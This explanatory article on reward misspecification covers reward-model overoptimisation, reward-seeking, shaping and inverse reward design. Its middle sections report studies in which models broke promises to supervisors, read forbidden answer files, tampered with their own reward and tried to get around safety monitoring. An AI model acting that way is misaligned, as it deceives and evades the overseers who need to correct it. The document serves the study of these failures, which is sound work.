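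### How an accurate reward model fails

Reward models are vulnerable to the same shift. Suppose a language model gives ordinary answers 99.9 per cent of the time, and a reward model scores these perfectly, with values from 0 to 1. The remaining 0.1 per cent are long, confident, useless answers. Their true value is 0, but the reward model gives them 2 because its training data contained hardly any like them. Its average error is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002, so it looks very accurate.

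Training on this reward makes the empty answers more common. A policy that gives only empty answers has a predicted reward of 2 and a true reward of 0. The reward model has not changed, but its average error on the policy's answers has risen from 0.002 to 2.

If training makes no answer more than C times as likely as it was, the reward model's average error can grow at most C-fold, and here C is 1,000. A low error on the original data therefore protects a policy less the further it moves from that data. Testing the reward model on more answers from the original language model would reveal little, since 999 in every 1,000 would be ordinary.

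The same shift misled Christiano and colleagues' Pong agents, whose reward model learned only from early comparisons. Pan and colleagues describe later Atari experiments in which Borja Ibarz and colleagues stopped updating the reward model while the agents kept training, and the agents ended with high predicted scores but low real ones. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, which misled its reward model.

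### When more optimisation makes answers worse

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far optimisation can move a language model before its quality falls. They used a fixed "gold" reward model as the true objective and trained proxy reward models on its labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies using either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n* sampling, in which the language model generates n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

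They measured distance with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL. To compute it, take the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become, and average this over the new policy's answers. For the policy that gives only empty answers, every answer has become 1,000 times as likely, so KL is log 1,000, or 6.9. If d is the square root of KL, the gold reward R, measured from its starting level, follows these curves:

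best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In each curve, α describes the early gain and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Their values differ between the methods and may depend on the proxy's size and the amount of data it learned from. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, best-of-n sampling raises quality by 1.6 at d = 2, 2.5 at d = 5, 1.6 at d = 8, and 0 at d = 10. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, reinforcement learning reaches a peak gain of about 1.8 near d = 4.5 and returns to its starting level near d = 12. The proxy's score keeps rising after the peak, so it doesn't show that quality is falling.

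Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence from the starting model than best-of-n sampling did, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. Larger language models performed better overall but gained less from optimisation. They over-optimised about as much as small ones, and their quality peaked at a similar KL divergence. In the traffic experiments, larger networks did more harm. One possible reason for the difference is that Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared models at equal distances from a pretrained starting point, while Pan and colleagues did not limit how far training moved each network.

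At a given KL distance, a KL penalty during reinforcement learning raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score.

Training without a separate reward model does not remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on human comparisons. When GPT-4 judged quality, the curve found for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Lambert, in course slides on reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes a recurring pattern in which training reward keeps climbing while scores on other tests peak and then decline.

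Razin and colleagues recommend widely separated scores for fast learning, but these scores also bring a policy to the peak and past it sooner.

### Habits that spread with the reward

A program that checks answers correctly avoids a reward model's errors, but training still strengthens everything that tends to accompany a correct answer.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form,

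change in a trait's average = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

Suppose a language model writes 100 answers, 50 of them correct, and flatters the user in 30 of the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones. If the model is then trained to imitate only the correct answers, the share of its answers that flatter the user rises from 50 to 60 per cent, even though the reward depends only on correctness. The equation gives the same increase. The covariance between flattery and reward is 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, and dividing it by the average reward of 0.5 gives 0.1.

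In the paper's main illustration, a small policy trained with GRPO received reward only for the quality of its actions. A trait that correlated with quality became more common during training, and one that correlated with poor quality became rarer. A trait that none of the available actions displayed could not spread, no matter how strongly it would have correlated with reward.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a related equation to forecast the training of a language model called Beam. In this equation, the change in a behaviour's log-odds depends on how many standard deviations its reward lies above that of the alternatives. Suppose a bad habit appears in 1 per cent of answers and its log-odds rise by 0.1 with each update. After 20 updates it appears in about 7 per cent of answers, after 46 in half, and after 92 in 99 per cent. A steady rise in log-odds can therefore look like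 a sudden change in behaviour.

For the reward itself, the equation is

dR/dt = κησ

where σ is the standard deviation of rewards within a group of answers and κη is a constant that the team fitted on one run. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. Using only measurements from before training, the equation for behaviours also predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards. The examples included overuse of templates and needless formatting, which are mild faults. The equation has no separate term for whether the designer wants a behaviour.

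### Models that aim at the grader

A model could earn reward on almost every task by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Researchers call this habit *reward-seeking*. It differs from reward hacking, because a reward-seeking model behaves well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour. Reward hacking also doesn't require any idea of a grader, since a model can learn to exploit a particular flaw without one.

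Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, explains that the habit could arise because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever internal patterns led to a rewarded action. One such pattern might favour a specific action in a specific situation, and another might favour any action the model predicts will lead to reward.

Training in varied environments could then favor a general reward-seeking strategy over tricks that each work in only one environment. Suppose a trick starts with 100 times the weight of the general strategy, both earn full reward where they apply, and each round of training doubles the weight of whatever earned reward. After 20 rounds in a single environment, both have doubled 20 times, so the trick still has 100 times the weight. If the 20 rounds are instead spread evenly over ten environments, each with its own trick, each trick doubles twice and the general strategy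 doubles 20 times. The general strategy then has about 2,600 times the weight of any one trick.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more careful toy model. In the model, even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start, enough diversity in training makes it dominate. Developers want that diversity because it also favours general skills. But these models simplify the learner. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* cautions that such motives are far from certain to arise, and that reward-seeking is only one of several that training could favour equally.

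Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for the habit in a real training run. They used four checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages, of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. To tell a reward-seeking model from one that follows its developers' wishes, they changed what each checkpoint believed about its grader:

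1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about a world in which the grader rewards one behaviour and the developer's leadership wants the opposite. A matching set swaps the two preferences.
2. The researchers train one copy of the checkpoint on each set. The documents describe only what the grader and the leadership want, never how AI models respond.
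3. Both copies do the same tasks, and the researchers compare how often each shows the behaviour.

The conflict in step 1 is essential. In early trials, the documents described only one party's wishes, and models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing.

One task required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it could not finish the job without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

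| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap also widened on a second task, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 sets of tasks. On average, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to the documents. The shift towards the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks and uncertain on the other two.

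To validate the method, they applied it to two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points before that training to 86 after. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, it rose from 2 to 15 points, and Redwood had independently judged that this model developed a weaker tendency to cheat.

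The o3 evidence comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the checkpoints are not the model OpenAI released. Training on invented documents may have side effects. On the promise task, it made the early checkpoint more honest under both beliefs, probably because the documents discussed honesty so much. The comparison between checkpoints is more reliable than any single percentage, because every checkpoint learned from the same documents.

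Newer models also show signs of reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

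### From cheating on tests to worse behaviour

Reward hacking in training may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues cite a November 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which training on overt reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training.

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), including MacDiarmid, then studied the consequences in a large experiment, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 production environments they knew could be hacked. They consider the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, a plausible example of what a normal training run might produce if the developer made no great effort to prevent cheating.

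Hacker-Opus learned to cheat on the training tasks and went much further in simulated tests of cybersecurity skills. It attacked outside systems that it had described as real to get the answers to a test. It also tampered with its own reward, tried to get around safety monitoring, and gave advice on biological weapons when a grader seemed likely to reward it. Its written reasoning strongly emphasised getting a high score. The checkpoint it was trained from never carried out an unauthorised attack.

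Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or no reward for misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or pursue reward beyond the current task. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* contrasts this with a 2025 experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues, in which a model that learned to write insecure code also began to give harmful advice and praise Hitler. Hacker-Opus refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but it could fail such a test when the prompt said its answer would be graded and it could see the grader.

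Qi and colleagues chose the environments for their flaws, so the experiment shows what a high rate of reward hacking can do, not how often ordinary training has this effect. Comparing the model with its starting checkpoint alone also cannot separate the effect of cheating from the effect of so much further training. A run of equal length on environments without these flaws would allow that comparison. It is clearer that a developer could miss the problem, because a model like this passes ordinary alignment tests.

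### Are dense or learned rewards easier to exploit?

An agent can often collect dense rewards repeatedly, a weakness that a single reward at the end doesn't have. If the boat race lasted 200 seconds, circling would earn 40 points and finishing would still earn 15. Pan and colleagues cite three more Atari games, Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist, in which an agent looped to keep collecting a small reward. The language-model agent that kept checking its inventory to satisfy a simple step rule is a recent example.

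Learned rewards add errors that nobody chose. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable" and recommend using them only to train a policy in a controlled setting, then testing the policy before deployment. But writing a reward carefully by hand doesn't prevent hacking either. People wrote all nine of Pan and colleagues' proxy rewards, as well as the benchmark reward that the flailing humanoids in BIRD satisfied.

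Rewards for the final result can fail in a different way, because they don't depend on how the agent reached it. The two models that Redwood trained to cheat were rewarded only for passing tests, with no supervision of their methods. Harry Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (2026), reports an experiment by the start-up Goodfire in which models worked on mathematics puzzles and could open a file of answers, though they were told not to. Ordinary training on success taught them to look almost every time. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* placed language models in four games with built-in loopholes, and the models often learned to exploit them without being told to.

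A sparse reward teaches more cheating when the task is harder. Suppose a model finds a way to cheat in one attempt out of 100. If it solves the task honestly in half of its attempts, only about 2 per cent of the rewarded attempts involve cheating. If it solves the task honestly once in 1,000 attempts, about 91 per cent do, and if the task is impossible, all of them do. Astral Codex Ten suggests that many automatically graded tasks were faulty or impossible, and so mainly taught models to cheat. A reward that accurately measures partial progress would help, because it gives the model something else to learn from.

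Most of this evidence doesn't show which kind of reward is safer, because the agents differ as well as the rewards. The dense-reward failures come mainly from small agents in games, which can stumble on a loop by doing slightly more of what they already do. Cheating on a test usually takes several deliberate steps. A small agent that starts with random actions would seldom find them, but a pretrained language model may already be able to carry them out.

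Fan and colleagues' experiments on household chores offer a closer comparison because the model and tasks stayed the same while the reward changed. The model completed fewer tasks with the simple step rule than with a reward for success alone, and more than twice as many with the decision model's scores. Both step rewards were dense, but only the decision model's scores tracked progress on the task.

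## Can the speed be kept without the wrong behaviour?

Fan and colleagues also counted completed chores, which is how they noticed that their simple step rule had failed. Every remedy for a misspecified reward depends on a second signal, like that count, that the designer trusts more than the reward that speeds up learning. The remedies differ in where this signal comes from and how much of it they use.

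### Potentials and the end of an episode

A designer who trusts the task's own reward and doubts only the helper reward, the extra reward meant to speed up learning, can turn the helper into a potential function. This leaves the best policies unchanged, whether a person, a network or a language model produced the helper. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to intrinsic rewards. In two small grid worlds, the conversion kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and could speed up training.

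The guarantee can fail when an episode ends, because the total reward then includes the discounted potential of the final state, and the agent can influence where it finishes. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits from a state whose potential is 0. One exit gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, while the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent earns 1,000γ at the first exit and 100 + 10γ at the second, so it prefers the exit with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99. At γ = 0.9, for example, it earns 900 at the first exit and 109 at the second.

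Grześ earlier proposed giving no shaping reward for the last move, but this can fail because the states just before the exits can also have unequal potentials. Setting the final state's potential to zero works because the last move then subtracts whatever potential the agent has built up. The same rule applies to a state where a time limit stops an attempt, although that state can keep its usual potential in attempts that pass through it.

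Canonaco and colleagues worked out when designers can ignore the problem. If the task is to reach a goal, shaping preserves the order of all policies that reach it within the time limit. In other tasks, the best policy stays best if episodes are long enough for discounting to shrink the leftover potential and any later rewards below the gap between the best and second-best policies. With γ = 0.99, a gap of 0.1, potentials of at most 1 and step rewards of at most 0.01, their formula requires episodes of 299 steps.

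A potential assigns a value to each state, but many hints are about actions. In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) gave agents a bonus for each action that matched a good policy for balancing a pole. Agents that simply added the bonus to the task's reward scored 499 out of 500. When they instead added the discounted change in the bonus from one step to the next, by analogy with a potential, they scored 9. If the bonus is 1 and γ is 0.99, a right action followed by another right action earns 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so the agent loses reward for acting correctly.

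### Potentials for clinical decisions

*MEDR* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026) replaces the task's reward entirely with potentials. Its system, medR, designs rewards for three intensive-care decisions: drugs and fluids for sepsis, ventilator settings, and dialysis dose. The agents could not experiment on patients, so they learned from the hospital records of 7,501, 2,168 and 857 people.

A language model chose the measurements that matter for each illness, and clinicians checked its choices. The language model then wrote several versions of a potential that scores the patient's health and gives old measurements less weight. The reward for each step is

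γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t) − λC(a)

where t is the time, C(a) is a charge for intensive treatment and λ is its weight. A program chose among the versions by how well their rewards matched the records, including whether patients survived.

The table compares medR with a reward for survival alone and with reward code that newer language models wrote in one pass. Based on the recorded treatments, the scores estimate how well each agent's policy would do, and higher is better.

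| Reward used for training | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival or death only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Best directly written code | −15.2 | −22.0 | −39.9 |
| medR with GPT-4 | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

medR's lead over directly written code is clear for sepsis, but the confidence intervals overlap for the other two tasks. For dialysis, medR barely differed from the survival reward. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the reward used for scoring, so the scores do not measure lives saved.

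The directly written code also lacked medR's selection among candidates, so the potential was only one of the differences. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues removed only the potential. The correlation between the reward and patients' outcomes fell from 0.68 to 0.44 for sepsis and from 0.69 to 0.41 for ventilation, but only from 0.60 to 0.54 for dialysis.

The shaping theorem's guarantee does not cover a badly chosen potential in medR, because medR has no separate survival reward whose best policies could be preserved. If the final potential were zero, every course of treatment would receive the same total reward, apart from the penalty for treatment intensity. The final potential therefore has to affect the total reward, which makes the potential itself the objective.

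### Learning how far to trust a helper reward

An outer loop can learn to ignore bad hints if it scores agents on the task's own reward. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, multiply the helper reward f by a learned weight z, which can differ between states and actions. This gives a problem with two levels:

outer loop: choose φ to maximise the expected total of r under the policy θ(φ)

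inner loop: θ(φ) = the policy that maximises the expected total of r + z_φ(s, a) × f(s, a)

Here r is the task's reward and φ stands for the parameters of the weight function. The agent trains on the mixture, but only r determines whether a weight rises or falls.

Hu and colleagues tested this on balancing a pole for up to 200 steps, with a task reward of −1 if the pole fell. They added a harmful helper reward that subtracted 0.1 whenever the pole moved closer to upright. Agents that simply added the helper reward to the task reward did badly throughout 1.2 million training steps. With continuous control of the force, two of the three versions of the new method kept the pole up for about 180 steps, close to agents with no helper reward, and the third kept it up for 130.

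The learned weights had become negative. A weight of −1 turns the 0.1 penalty for straightening the pole into a 0.1 reward, so a consistently wrong hint is as informative as a right one once the outer loop has learned to reverse its sign. New agents that started with these weights learned much faster and ended with better policies than agents without a helper.

Using separate weights for different states, rather than a single weight for the entire task, slowed learning when the helper was wholly good or wholly bad. It worked better when the helper was right for a pole leaning one way and wrong for a pole leaning the other.

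BARFI, a method by Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, also learns an additional reward and the discount factor. Its outer score penalises a high discount factor, which favours rewards that let the agent recognise good actions without looking far ahead. They tested it with the good pole-balancing hint, a misleading one that rewarded copying a poor policy, and two hints for driving the underpowered car out of its valley.

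| Use of the helper | Pole, good hint | Pole, misleading hint | Car, good hint | Car, partly useful hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the task's reward | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Change in the helper | 9.0 | 500.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

BARFI was the only method that did well in all four cases. The second row's perfect score with the misleading hint doesn't show robustness, because the same conversion ruined the good hint.

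An outer loop can correct only faults that lower its score. If agents never receive the task's reward, the score stays the same whatever the weights are, so the outer loop has no basis for changing them. If the outer score is the points total in CoastRunners, the outer loop will learn weights that favour hitting the targets in the lagoon.

*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the two-level problem is well defined only if the inner loop has a single best policy or all its best policies score equally on the true objective. Otherwise, the same weights can look good or bad depending on which of the tied policies the agent learns. *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (2021) notes that a helper can hinder the agent while the outer loop is still learning the helper.

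### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer who has no reliable score may still have watched an agent behave well in a test environment. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, use that fact. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour where they test them, and treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. If w̃ is the written reward, M the test environment and w a candidate for the true reward, then

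P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before the robot sees the written reward. The vector φ̃ describes the behaviour that the written reward produces in M, such as how many squares of each terrain the robot crosses, and w·φ̃ is the value of that behaviour under w. β is higher for more skilled designers. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. A candidate w therefore becomes more likely if the written reward's behaviour scores higher under w than the behaviour the alternatives would have produced.

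Suppose a designer gives a robot a reward of 10 for reaching a target, −1 for each square of dirt it crosses and −3 for each square of grass. In the test environment, the robot crosses four squares of dirt instead of taking a shortcut over two squares of grass. For simplicity, assume that β = 1 and that the designer could have written only one other reward function, which would have sent the robot over the grass.

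If the designer dislikes grass at −3 per square, the dirt route is worth 6 and the grass route 4. The designer then has a chance of e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁴), or 88 per cent, of writing the reward that leads over dirt. If the designer likes grass at +3 per square, the grass route is worth 16 and the chance falls to 0.005 per cent. A robot given the reward that leads over dirt can therefore be confident that the designer dislikes grass.

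The test environment has no lava. Candidates that value lava at −20, 0 and +20 therefore all fit the evidence equally well, and their probabilities do not change. Suppose each has a probability of one third when the robot meets lava for the first time:

| Route | Written reward (lava = 0) | Average over candidates | Worst candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dirt squares and one lava square | 8 | 8 | −12 |
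| Detour over six dirt squares | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The robot drives into the lava if it takes the written reward literally or averages over the candidate rewards, but it takes a detour around the lava if it plans for the worst candidate.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested worst-case planning on simulated maps with 5 per cent lava. Robots that planned this way entered the lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally, even with no lava detector and only 50 raw measurements per square. All the robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

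Worst-case planning also makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. It needs a reference point, because adding a constant to one candidate reward's values can change which candidate is worst. In these experiments, comparing each plan with the behaviour seen in the test environment worked best. The method also requires solving many planning problems, and it fails if no candidate is close to the true reward.

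*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends inverse reward design by letting the designer write a separate reward for each test environment and combining these rewards as evidence of the intended one. Neither method would have prevented the boat's failure in CoastRunners, because the boat failed in the environment it trained in. Inverse reward design protects against failures in new environments and relies on somebody having checked that the reward works in the original ones.

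### Optimising less where the reward is uncertain

Worst-case planning also works with learned reward models. Developers can train several models on the same human comparisons, each with different random starting weights, and use the lowest score. Suppose three models give an ordinary answer scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and a strange answer scores of 2.4, 0.9 and −0.3. The strange answer has the higher average, 1.0 against 0.8, but the ordinary answer is chosen because its lowest score is 0.7 against −0.3.

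Such an *ensemble* detects only errors that its members disagree about. If the human judges all preferred long, confident answers, every model will learn that preference, and even the lowest score for such an answer will be high. Pessimism also discourages the agent from trying good behaviour that the models have not seen.

Another limit is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, usually β times the KL divergence. For a fixed reward, the best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose 99.9 per cent of a language model's answers are ordinary and score 0.5, while 0.1 per cent are empty but confident and wrongly score 2.

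| Penalty weight β | Share of empty answers after training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 64% |
| 0.1 | 99.97% |

A strong penalty keeps the exploit rare, but it would equally hold back an answer that was just as rare but deserved its score of 2. This loses some of the speed that the reward was supposed to provide. The penalty also makes sense only if the starting policy is worth staying close to, which is not true for an agent that begins with random moves.

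Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw no measurable gain from the penalty at a given distance, so stopping training early might work just as well. However, choosing when to stop requires an independent measure of quality.

### Inspecting a reward before training

Checking a reward function before training could keep a designer from training an agent on a bad one. EPIC, which Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2021, compares two reward functions directly. It removes any potential-based shaping from both and measures how strongly they correlate over a chosen set of moves. The comparison requires a trusted reward, so it suits a designer who has a trusted but slow reward and wants to test a faster one.

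Distance is also an incomplete guide to how well a reward trains agents, since the BIRD team's searches improved policies without reducing it.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compare a reward's ranking of behaviours with a person's. If there are no ties, their score is

(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

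In their example, a car earns 10 for a safe journey, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes one time in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks this driver above a parked car, while most people would choose the parked car. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, for a score of (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. With a crash penalty larger than 90, the reward would also rank the parked car above this driver.

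Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for the hungry-thirsty grid. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time without the score and 93 per cent with it. Average decision time fell from 661 to 334 seconds, but the difference was not statistically significant, and these times exclude the time needed to rank the behaviours. The ranking came from the task's own measure, used in place of an expert's judgement.

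A follow-up used a human expert's choices between 148 pairs of clips. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), practitioners set eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. Rewards from the six people who saw the score led to successful landings 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the five who did not. These averages are uncertain because the groups were so small. Those who saw the score did only slightly less work, making 44 adjustments on average compared with 50.

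They therefore turned the score into a loss function that trains a reward model directly. The loss for any one pair cannot exceed 2, which limits the influence of a mistaken label. On three simulated control tasks, the resulting rewards matched or outperformed those from the usual loss for human comparisons.

Ranking checks can miss behaviour that is missing from the sample. If people rank only boats that finish the race, at different speeds, the CoastRunners reward may get a perfect score. Adding a clip of a boat circling in the lagoon would expose the fault, but the designer has to find that behaviour first. Muslimani and colleagues recommend collecting varied behaviour from agents partly trained on different rewards, which uses some of the experience the check is meant to save.

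### How much of the saving survives?

The door with the 20-press code shows how a trusted signal can preserve most of the speed of an unreliable reward. Suppose the reward for each press is consistently wrong for some presses, but the door opens only for the right code. After one attempt, the agent has a guess at the whole code. It tries that guess, then every code that differs from it by one press, then by two, and so on until the door opens.

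| Presses with a wrong reward | Attempts needed, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 22 |
| 2 | 212 |
| 5 | 21,701 |
| 10 | 616,667 |

Without any rewards for single presses, the agent needs about 524,000 attempts on average. The rewards therefore still save most of those attempts when one or two of them are wrong, but save none when ten are wrong. If all 20 are wrong, an agent that also tries the reversed code needs at most three attempts. Hu and colleagues' agents benefited from negative weights in a similar way.

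Each attempt also requires checking the door. A sensor can do that with almost no effort, but if a person has to walk over and look, two wrong rewards could mean more than 200 trips. For real tasks, the extra resources needed depend on the remedy. Potential-based shaping needs no extra experience once somebody has written the potential. Hu and colleagues' outer loop uses more computation, but they gave it the same number of training steps as the other methods. Scoring with an ensemble of five reward models takes five times as much computation as scoring with one.

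Ranking checks use little experience if varied clips already exist. In the hungry-thirsty grid, the score from 12 clips of up to 200 steps each, at most 2,400 steps in total, correlated strongly with the score from 1,200 clips. If training an agent on a reward took a million steps, rejecting that reward beforehand would save many times more steps than the check used. But a check saves nothing when every candidate passes, as in the BIRD team's test against expert demonstrations.

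The trusted signal also has to cover the behaviour that training eventually produces. To avoid failures like that of Christiano and colleagues' Pong agents, people have to keep judging new clips as the agent changes. These later judgements should count towards the human effort the reward requires, along with the ones that produced it.
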